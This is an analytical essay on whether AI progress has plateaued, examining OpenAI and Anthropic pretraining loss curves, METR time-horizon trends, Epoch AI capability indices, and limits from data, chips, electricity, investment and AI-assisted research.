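A single company can stall because it chose a bad method, lost important staff or used its computing power to serve customers. If several developers with different data, chips and research teams stalled within the same few months, a common technical limit would be more likely, though a chip shortage or an agreement to slow down could also affect them all.

Unreleased models would provide some of the best evidence. If a company publishes nothing better for a year, outsiders can rarely tell whether it has nothing better or is keeping a stronger model for its own researchers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusual access to the company's internal evidence. Before publication, however, Anthropic removed most of what they had found most informative, saying this would protect information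 that could help competitors. Readers could therefore see METR's conclusions but not check them. Even so, if an assessment of this kind found no stronger models at several companies, that would be much better evidence of a plateau than a year without better releases.

### Signals that look like a plateau

The most familiar false sign of diminishing returns is a benchmark that models have nearly completed. A model that improves from 98% to 99% has halved its errors, but its score has risen by only one point. In a simulated cyberattack used by McFadyen and colleagues, success and failure produced similar plateaus. Extra tokens stopped helping both the oldest and the newest model tested. The older one had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while the newer one had already completed most of the steps.

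A disappointing release is weak evidence of diminishing returns too. GPT-5 set a record of 150.0 on the Epoch index in August 2025, and two months later GPT-5 Pro raised it by only 0.3. But six weeks after that, Gemini 3 Pro raised the record by almost three points.

Some models are less capable than they could be because their developers wanted them to be cheap to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers deliberately train small models on far more text than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens takes the same amount of computing to train as Chinchilla. The Chinchilla formula, with its 2022 constants, gives the smaller model a slightly worse loss (about 1.96 instead of 1.94), but the model needs only about a tenth of the computing to produce each token. A company that released several such models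 in a row might appear to have stopped advancing when it was cutting prices.

Changes to a test can also change the measured trend. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, it warned that the trend in time horizons was somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, it had timed people on only 5 and estimated the times for the rest. If a benchmark's owners replace easy tasks with hard ones, scores can fall even though no model has become worse. Evaluators can correct for this by running some older models on the new version.

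### A "wall" in one test

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) argues for a plateau, but the argument fails several of these checks. Shukla plots training computing against scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and draws an S-shaped curve through the results for two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. The curve levels off near 95%. According to the essay, a tenfold increase in computing added about 12 percentage points at the newer model's scale, but would add about 3 points at ten times that scale and less than 1 point beyond a hundred times that scale.

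The flattening is partly built into the method. An S-shaped curve always levels off, and scores on a test with a maximum of 100% must eventually level off too. The curve would look the same whether models were about to master the test or about to stop improving at everything, so it cannot show which is happening. Two anchor models are also very few for estimating where a curve bends.

Shukla also misapplies the exponent 0.34 from the Chinchilla formula, using it for computing power when it describes model size. When model size and data grow together, the published constants imply an exponent of about 0.15 for computing power. With the higher exponent, the predicted gains both arrive and run out sooner.

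MMLU-Pro was also an unlucky choice of test. It is one of the four tests on which Zhang and colleagues found a stable boundary, and models already score close to that boundary after pretraining. Later training improves MMLU-Pro scores little but mathematics scores a great deal, so a researcher who looks only at MMLU-Pro will miss much of what reinforcement learning does.

Shukla concludes that scale alone will not lead to human-level AI, which is a narrower claim than the essay's title makes, and expects developers to find improvements elsewhere. The evidence supports the claim that by 2025 extra computing power was raising scores on this test only slightly, but it cannot support a claim about AI progress as a whole.

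### How long to wait

A stall becomes visible sooner when the trend is faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons, the length of tasks models can complete, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models now manage tasks of up to about 27 hours. If no model set a new record for a year, the frontier would still be at about 27 hours when the trend had reached roughly 270.

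A few months without a record would be much weaker evidence. After six months the frontier would be at about a third of the trend value, and a single measurement can be wrong by more than that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) discusses a model with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours and a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 5.5 times the estimate. The trend takes almost nine months to rise that much at its current rate, so an error this large could make progress appear to stall for most of a year.

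The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and doubling times changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects all models alike barely changes the doubling time.

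Distinguishing a plateau from a slowdown takes longer. If the doubling time returned to seven months, METR's original estimate, time horizons would still more than triple in a year, but they would be only about a third as long as on the current trend. If progress stopped completely, they would be a tenth as long. With measurements as uncertain as Cotra's, one new result might not separate these cases. The difference would be clearer after two years, when horizons would be about a tenth as long as on the current trend if progress had slowed and a hundredth as long if it had stopped. A year without progress at several companies, on several tests where models could still improve, would be strong evidence of a sharp slowdown. It would take at least one more such year to show a plateau.

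| Signal | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run misses the loss forecast made from smaller runs | Pretraining is giving less than predicted | The formula may fit badly, or the forecast may reach too far beyond the earlier runs |
| Loss keeps falling but abilities do not improve | Better text prediction no longer brings useful skills | Later training or the harness may not yet make use of what the model has learned |
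| Gains shrink on tests with room left | Finished models are improving more slowly | The real ceiling may be well below 100%, or the scale may compress large gains |
| Reinforcement learning and inference compute do not make up the difference | Developers are running out of other ways to improve models | Poor practice problems, small token budgets or weak tools can flatten the curve |
| Cost per task rises faster than task length | Progress depends on spending that may not last | Prices also reflect profits and shortages, and new models often become cheaper |
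| Several developers stall together | They have probably reached a common technical limit | A chip shortage or an agreement to slow down would look similar |
| Unreleased models are no better than public ones | Companies are not holding back stronger models | Companies control what outsiders can see and publish |
| No new record for a year | Progress has slowed sharply | Long tasks are hard to measure, and the test may have changed |

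## Has progress slowed so far?

AI progress as a whole has not slowed, but progress in pretraining nearly stopped for almost three years. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, most of OpenAI's base models (models as they stand after pretraining) hardly got better at predicting text. The finished models still became much more capable because OpenAI improved them in other ways, and in 2026 pretraining started to improve again. Many commentators announced a plateau on three occasions during the flat years, each time drawing too broad a conclusion from something real they had noticed.

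### The plateaus of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic a few days later. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

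A model can reach exactly the loss that the scaling laws predict and still disappoint its users, so the reporting didn't establish that the laws had broken down, though many commentators concluded that they had. OpenAI also had another way to improve its models by then. It had previewed the reasoning model o1 in September, and it announced the much stronger o3 six weeks after the first report about Orion.

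OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Developers paid about 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, and many users noticed little difference. OpenAI's own measurements, published 21 months after the release, suggest that making models much bigger still helped, although the usual conclusion had been that it no longer did. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 scored about the same on pretraining loss as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, and treats it as the one exception to years of flat results at OpenAI. The larger model predicted text better, but the improvement was expensive to deliver and hard for users to see. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers within five months.

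The loudest claims that progress had slowed came after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) described the model as "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models", but many people had expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and didn't get it. Sam Altman also said that the software that controls when GPT-5 thinks for longer was broken for part of the first day, so people received weaker answers than the model could give. Within a week, *The New Yorker* published an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport titled "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?"

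Much of the disappointment came from the timing of releases. GPT-4o scores 127 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and GPT-5 scores 150, a gain of 23 points in 15 months. But o3, released four months before GPT-5, already scored 149, so GPT-5 was a one-point improvement for people who had used o3 and a 23-point improvement for those who moved straight from GPT-4o. In the seven months after GPT-5, the best score rose by another nine points, or about 15 a year. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the frontier trend, which Ivanov cites as 16.6 points a year.

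The longest real gap between records came earlier, when few people were talking about a plateau. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release. The longest lead since then, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. Other companies were still catching up with GPT-4 during that year, so the flat record reflected one company's lead more than a limit that everyone had reached. Still, someone looking only at the top score in early 2024 could reasonably have argued that AI had stalled.

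### OpenAI's loss record

Outsiders could only guess what had happened to pretraining until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's losses for models going back to GPT-3.5. Losses are easier to picture when converted into the probability that a model typically assigned to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
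| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

The table leaves out the long flat stretch in the middle. Mowshowitz went through the individual data points and finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Improvement resumes with GPT-5.3. The drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 is very large, and an unreleased internal model is lower still.

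OpenAI's finished models improved a great deal while the loss stayed about the same. Lorica compares GPT-4o and o3, which have similar losses. The 22-point gap between them amounts to about 16 months of progress at the frontier rate of 16.6 points a year.

Reasoning does not show up in the loss because researchers measure loss by asking the base model for the next token immediately, with no chance to work anything out in writing first. Pachocki acknowledges this. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's post states that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, does not reduce the model's perplexity.

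Raschka reads the record as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued and had only become "boring" next to reinforcement learning. That is right about 2026 and GPT-4.5, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of 2023 to 2025. Raschka also asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date, which is the most useful missing piece. A flat loss would mean scaling had failed if OpenAI had used ten times as much compute on a base model, but it would be expected if OpenAI had kept its ordinary base models at about the same scale and spent the money on reinforcement learning. The published chart is consistent with either explanation, although GPT-4.5 is some evidence for the second.

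### METR's analysis of the record

Two days after OpenAI published its figures, Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham at METR, fitted two connected straight lines to them, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The lines fit best when they met in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The typical probability of a correct token grew by about 2% a year before the break and by about 17% a year after it. Even the slower rate overstates progress in the flat years. Three and a half years at 0.022 a year comes to about 0.08, which is the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so nearly all the improvement along the first line happened at its beginning.

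The figure of seven times is less certain than the two rates it is calculated from. Because the earlier rate is so close to zero, a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. If the earlier rate were 0.016, the later one would be about ten times as fast, and if it were 0.039, only four times. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. Any ratio in that range contradicts the idea that pretraining is now nearing its limits.

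How soon further advances arrive depends heavily on whether the new rate lasts. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would get there from 0.76 in about five or six months at the rate since February, or in about three years at the old rate. The forecast of what will appear at that level is much less certain than the arithmetic because, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when he saw the chart, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

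### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, twelve days after Pachocki's post, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve. It helps show whether pretraining had stalled everywhere or only at OpenAI.

Anthropic's loss kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. METR added an analysis of Anthropic's curve to its earlier post. According to Techkoll, the evaluators think Anthropic's loss has probably fallen faster in 2026 as well, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because no flat stretch came before it. The two companies used different test texts, so the curves don't show whose base models predict text better. Their shapes can still be compared, and if pretraining had reached a general technical limit in 2023, Anthropic's loss should have flattened too.

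Kaplan also reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability scores at Anthropic but hardly changed the loss. The same happened at OpenAI, so the difference between GPT-4o and o3 is unlikely to have been a quirk of OpenAI's tests.

### Is the break real?

Toby Ord, who argued in 2025 that pretraining was stalling, suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. His main point is that OpenAI tested its models on code. Developers have put more and more code into their training data, so newer models would do better on this test even if they had not improved at predicting text in general.

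Ivanov's study of open-weight models took 19 reasoning models and measured the perplexity of their base models on nine collections of text, three each of web pages, code and a mixture of other material. All the text was newer than any of the models' training data. Models that did well on code also did well on the rest, and the main results hardly changed with the kind of text used. These findings weaken Ord's objection but don't remove it, because none of the 19 models came from OpenAI, and a company that suddenly trained on far more code could still be an exception.

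A second doubt arises because OpenAI had, as it admits, only a small amount of held-out code, which makes each loss less certain. But all the models were tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard passage would tend to shift all their scores together. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a long flat stretch followed by a series of models that each do better than the last. Mowshowitz also thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

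The third doubt is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, and each one is harder to predict. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's average loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer cuts the passage into only 900 tokens, an equally good model has the same total but an average of 1.01, so it looks worse.

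An uncorrected switch of tokenizer would therefore have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the flat years may have been less flat than they look. It could not have caused the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

### Catching up, or something new?

Even if the drop is real, the faster trend may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was mostly catching up. According to gw, it was widely known that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then in about March 2026, around the time of METR's break, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

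On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large training runs, applied two years' worth of ordinary human research at once, and used computing power that it had not been able to use well before. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for one or two further increases in scale, perhaps overlapping. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

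The rival explanation is that AI models have begun to speed up research on pretraining. If gw is right, the loss should soon start falling more slowly again as the backlog runs out, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve.

Anthropic's curve came out after gw's comment and partly supports it. A company that had kept improving its pretraining would have no catching up to do, and Anthropic's curve does bend less sharply than OpenAI's. But it seems to bend too, and OpenAI's earlier failures can't explain that. Catching up may account for much of the sevenfold difference, but there may also have been some general acceleration in 2026. The losses of the next few models should help distinguish between these explanations.

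### Why the capability scores did not jump

Finished models did not suddenly begin to improve several times faster in early 2026, though one might expect them to have done so if base models did. According to Techkoll, METR finds no break at that time in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index (MCI).

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered an explanation on 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict a single token, which the loss measures. They also differ in how well they use many tokens in a row, for example to plan, check their work and correct mistakes. Tests like those behind the ECI and the MCI let a model write at length before answering, so both abilities raise the score. OpenAI's models may have gained mostly from better use of many tokens during the flat years, and more from better single-token prediction since then.

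An invented example shows how this could keep an index rising at a steady rate. Suppose that before 2026 better prediction added 1 point a year to the score and better use of long outputs added 14, and that afterwards they added 9 and 6. The index would rise by 15 points a year throughout, while the loss curve would bend sharply.

The note is preliminary work, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its full reports. The explanation also requires something of a coincidence, that progress in using long outputs slowed at about the time pretraining sped up. That is possible, since it is roughly what one would expect from Ord's argument about the rising cost of reinforcement learning, and OpenAI may also have moved researchers and computing from reinforcement learning to pretraining. If the explanation is right, the 2026 break should be visible on tests that allow only a short, immediate answer.

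### Trends in what models can do

Growth in METR's time horizons has not slowed either. In 2025, METR first estimated that the horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. It noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024, but it had only six models as evidence. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later revision that confirmed the speedup, with horizons doubling about every three and a half months among the more recent models.

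Kinniment and colleagues estimated almost the same figure, 3.6 months, in November 2026, so the rate seems to have doubled around 2024 and stayed about there. The best models managed tasks of about an hour in March 2025. At the original rate they would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, but METR measured up to 27 hours. The comparison is rough because METR introduced harder tasks in between.

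ErnestScribbler found that METR's time horizons would be 28% to 47% longer if the calculation accounted for people who tried a task and failed, but the correction would not flatten the trend.

Epoch AI tested for a change of pace more formally. For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, the researchers took four measures of ability:

- the ECI;
- METR's time horizons;
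- an index that they built from several mathematics tests;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

They fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning constant progress, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date. A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data, so the researchers judged the curves on how well they predicted later models. They fitted each curve to the earlier models only, checked its predictions for the models of the next six months, then added one more model and repeated this. They also prepared the data in four ways. One corrected for the fact that companies now release models more often, which can make progress look faster than it is.

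Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, fit all three measures best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the data don't show how fast progress will be in future.

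WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on working under such limits, which may be why it did not speed up progress on this test. A speed-up may also have been hard to detect, because the data covered only about a year before reasoning models.

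That result points to a weakness in the other three measures. They consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. They also overlap in the models they cover. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way in subjects where answers are harder to check. Still, progress on WeirdML V2 was constant, and none of the four measures showed a slowdown.

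### One speed-up or two?

People who study these trends now argue about how much progress has accelerated, and much of the argument concerns Anthropic. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It thought that AI had probably driven much of the acceleration by helping with research, but it had no decisive evidence and stressed the uncertainty, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

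The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a less dramatic reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts. The ECI frontier began advancing roughly twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. This reflected an acceleration at OpenAI, which then overtook its rivals and set most of the records. Anthropic's models show no similar acceleration until late 2025, when their pace also doubled.

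nostalgebraist points out that the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it originally did, as it would be if the whole industry had doubled its speed twice. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its speed once, when it adopted reinforcement learning on a large scale, and Anthropic did so a year later than OpenAI. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either sped up, so it was still slightly faster after both had, and it took the lead.

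This has the advantage of explaining both episodes the same way. Nobody credited AI assistants with the 2024 acceleration, because the agents of that time weren't good enough to help much. But the argument relies on sparse, noisy data, and it doesn't rule out some help from AI at Anthropic. Another commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

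The answer also depends on the choice of index. Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's disagree about recent progress, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of why. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics when scoring the strongest models. Both could be accurate for the skills they measure.

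Neither reading suggests the plateau that some people hope for. Progress is fast in both, and they differ on whether it is steady, as nostalgebraist argues, or may be self-reinforcing, as METR suggests.

### The case for a hidden stall

The best evidence that something has stalled comes from a stricter standard of success. Most programming benchmarks count a model's code as correct if it passes automatic tests. METR also looked at whether a software project's maintainers would accept the code into the project. This is a much higher bar, since code can pass every test and still be badly organised or hard to maintain. The length of task that models completed half the time was 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only 8 minutes when judged by whether maintainers would accept the code.

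*Are LLMs not getting better?*, an essay about these data, disputes the gentle upward trend that METR drew through the merge rates. It argues that the rates rose once, towards the end of 2024, and that there is no evidence of improvement from early 2025 on. If so, the models' rising scores over that period brought little benefit to the people who had to work with their code.

The essay shows that benchmark scores can rise while usefulness, by one sensible measure, does not. But merge rates were available for only a few models, which makes it hard to tell slow, steady improvement from a single jump. The data also predate the models that METR tested in November 2026. Those models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's newer programming and optimisation tasks, and they were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. These results don't show whether maintainers would accept the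 models' code more often. The most direct way to find out would be to repeat the merge study with current models.

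## Could progress still stall on its own?

Progress could still stall without anyone choosing to stop it, but it is much more likely to slow down than to level off. A shortage of data, chips, electricity or money would hold developers back. Most of these shortages have a partial remedy, though, and AI models now do some of the research that finds remedies.

### Data

Developers could run out of human-written text to train on. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. A company could reach this limit quite suddenly. If it trains on 50 trillion tokens today and increases that 2.6-fold a year, the growth rate that Hobbs and colleagues report, it would need more than 300 trillion in less than two years.

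Developers can also choose their text better. An experiment by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), suggests that this has mattered a great deal. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained small models with combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

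A model trained on the 2025 text needed a twelfth as much computing to reach a given score as one trained on the 2019 text. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced the computing needed by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44. The 2019 text had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The later collections drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and some of their makers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model.

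If better data has driven most of the progress in pretraining, and nobody can produce a second internet, pretraining could lose its main source of improvement. Patel and Han raise this possibility but say they have no active reason to expect it.

The experiment's ratio may not hold for frontier models. Its largest training runs used almost 60,000 times less compute than Chinchilla. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit a lot from carefully chosen text, while a very large model can take in almost anything that might be useful. Strict filtering may even harm a large model, because it leaves less text and developers have to repeat it many times. The experiment also understates the value of research on models, because much of that research went into preventing failures that occur only in enormous training runs.

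Synthetic data, which is text written by AI models, is the obvious replacement for human text. AI companies use it widely, but Patel and Han did not test how far it can extend a collection without making models worse. In earlier research, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that the rarer kinds of text gradually disappear if each model trains on the output of the one before. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that developers can largely avoid this damage by adding synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it.

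The falling losses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that neither company has yet run short of useful data, though the loss curves don't show how much of the improvement came from synthetic text. Reinforcement learning also depends more on problems with checkable answers than on human writing, and computers can generate such problems almost without limit in mathematics and programming. A data shortage would therefore do the most damage in subjects where people disagree about what a good answer is.

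### Chips and electricity

Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In some of the data, growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

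A company whose computing power grows fourfold a year has 100 times as much after 3.3 years. At 2.5-fold a year, the same increase takes five years. Even if chip sales stayed at today's level, the world's total computing power would double in about 13 months, assuming that sales had previously grown steadily and that old chips stayed in use. The next doubling would take more than two years. This would be a marked slowdown, but developers would still have more computing power every year.

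Capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than computing power, at 4.6-fold in a year compared with 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. To produce each token, a chip has to read a model's weights from memory, so newer chips with faster memory can run more agents than their arithmetic speed alone would suggest. Epoch AI expects the growth in agent capacity to slow too.

Memory also currently limits chip production, according to *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). Manufacturers can end that shortage by building more factories, but this takes years. A war or blockade around Taiwan would be much worse, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Existing chips would keep working, but hardly any new ones would arrive until other countries had built replacement factories. This is the supply problem most likely to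 cause a stall lasting several years.

The leading companies' computing power can grow faster than the world's supply for a while, as they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. This can't continue for long. A company that started with a tenth of the world's AI computing power and grew fourfold a year, while the total grew 2.5-fold a year, would have all of it in about five years.

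Electricity sets a similar limit. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the figure were 30 gigawatts today and doubled every year, it would reach 480 gigawatts in four years, roughly the average consumption of the United States. More efficient chips would delay this, and companies can build their own power plants, but growth at that rate would have to slow by the early 2030s. The largest sites showed little sign of a power limit by mid-2026. The record for computing power in a single data centre had doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

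### Money

Investors can change their minds faster than manufacturers can build factories, so money is the input that could shrink fastest. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 shows how much depends on continued growth. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. But revenue grew by only about 47% over the previous quarter, after growing by about 144% the quarter before. Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is equal to 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

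Revenue growth of 47% a quarter is still very fast, about 4.7-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the same quarter. Revenue is therefore growing only slightly faster than spending on computing. If revenue growth fell to 20% a quarter, the company would take in about $35 billion in the third quarter of 2027, while its computing would cost $40 billion on the present trend. Anthropic would then have to raise the difference from investors or buy less computing.

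Earlier in 2026, growth in the frontier companies' combined revenue seemed to be accelerating. Todd calculated that revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026, excluding Google's Gemini. Todd asked whether Anthropic could maintain its tenfold growth as its share of the total rose. Third-quarter results suggest that it can't, though one quarter is weak evidence.

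The companies that build data centres are financially stretched too. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings, which would make them more vulnerable if lenders become more cautious.

Demand for AI makes a collapse less likely for now. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. But a shortage of chips can also slow research, since a company then has to choose between serving customers and running experiments.

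If investment fell sharply, companies would cancel chip orders, delay data centres and run fewer experiments. Chips already installed would keep working and might become cheaper to rent. Models already in training would still come out, so outsiders might notice little for the first few months. The slowdown would appear when the next training runs were no bigger than the last. Even then, researchers could keep finding better methods, so a crash would produce a plateau only if they also stopped finding them.

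### AI that does AI research

Recursive self-improvement could make up for slower growth in chips or money. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). On tasks that would take four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed during those months, so the improvement may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

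OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team's staff they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. The question was hypothetical, so people may have named a higher share than they would if they actually had to dismiss anyone.

METR's evaluators estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3-fold or threefold. Across models from all developers, they found that the benchmark trend had accelerated only 1.4-fold.

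### What could limit AI's help

Writing code is only part of research, and readers discussing an estimate by METR's Thomas Kwa worked out how much this limits the gains from faster coding. If a researcher spends half the week coding and half on other work that nobody can speed up, and every result needs both, then even instantaneous coding would at most double the researcher's output. If coding took only a fifth of the week, output would rise by at most 25%.

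Judgement is one of the hardest parts of research to hand over to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) notes that people still set research priorities and that high-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what agents write. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, so this limit may already be weakening. Their account also suggests that AI contributed to the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, in addition to any catching up.

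Experiments need computing power as well as ideas. If agents propose a thousand experiments but the company has only enough chips to run fifty, most will go untested. OpenAI expects researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects computing power to become more important as other obstacles shrink. Slower growth in chip supply would therefore reduce the benefit of using agents for research, although agents can also find experiments that need less computing power.

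Checking results takes time too. OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-written mathematics papers the day after releasing them because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others the same day. In machine learning, an improvement that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and finding out can require an expensive training run.

Whether AI research speeds up or slows down also depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. In a simple model, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling efficiency also doubles the research done each month.

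| Doubling of efficiency | Time needed if r = 2 | Time needed if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 2 years |
| Third | 6 months | 4 years |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 8 years |

Each doubling comes sooner than the last if r is above 1, but takes longer if r is below 1, even though AI is doing all the work. Progress in the right-hand column soon looks much like a plateau. Nobody knows r precisely for AI research, and it could fall as researchers use up the easy ideas. In reality, companies would also keep adding chips, which would shorten all these times.

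### Forecasts

Forecasters have expected a slowdown before. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, partly because pretraining seemed to be delivering less. It also predicted that time horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years. Kinniment and colleagues' latest estimate of the doubling time is about 110 days. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing. Growth had not slowed by November 2026.

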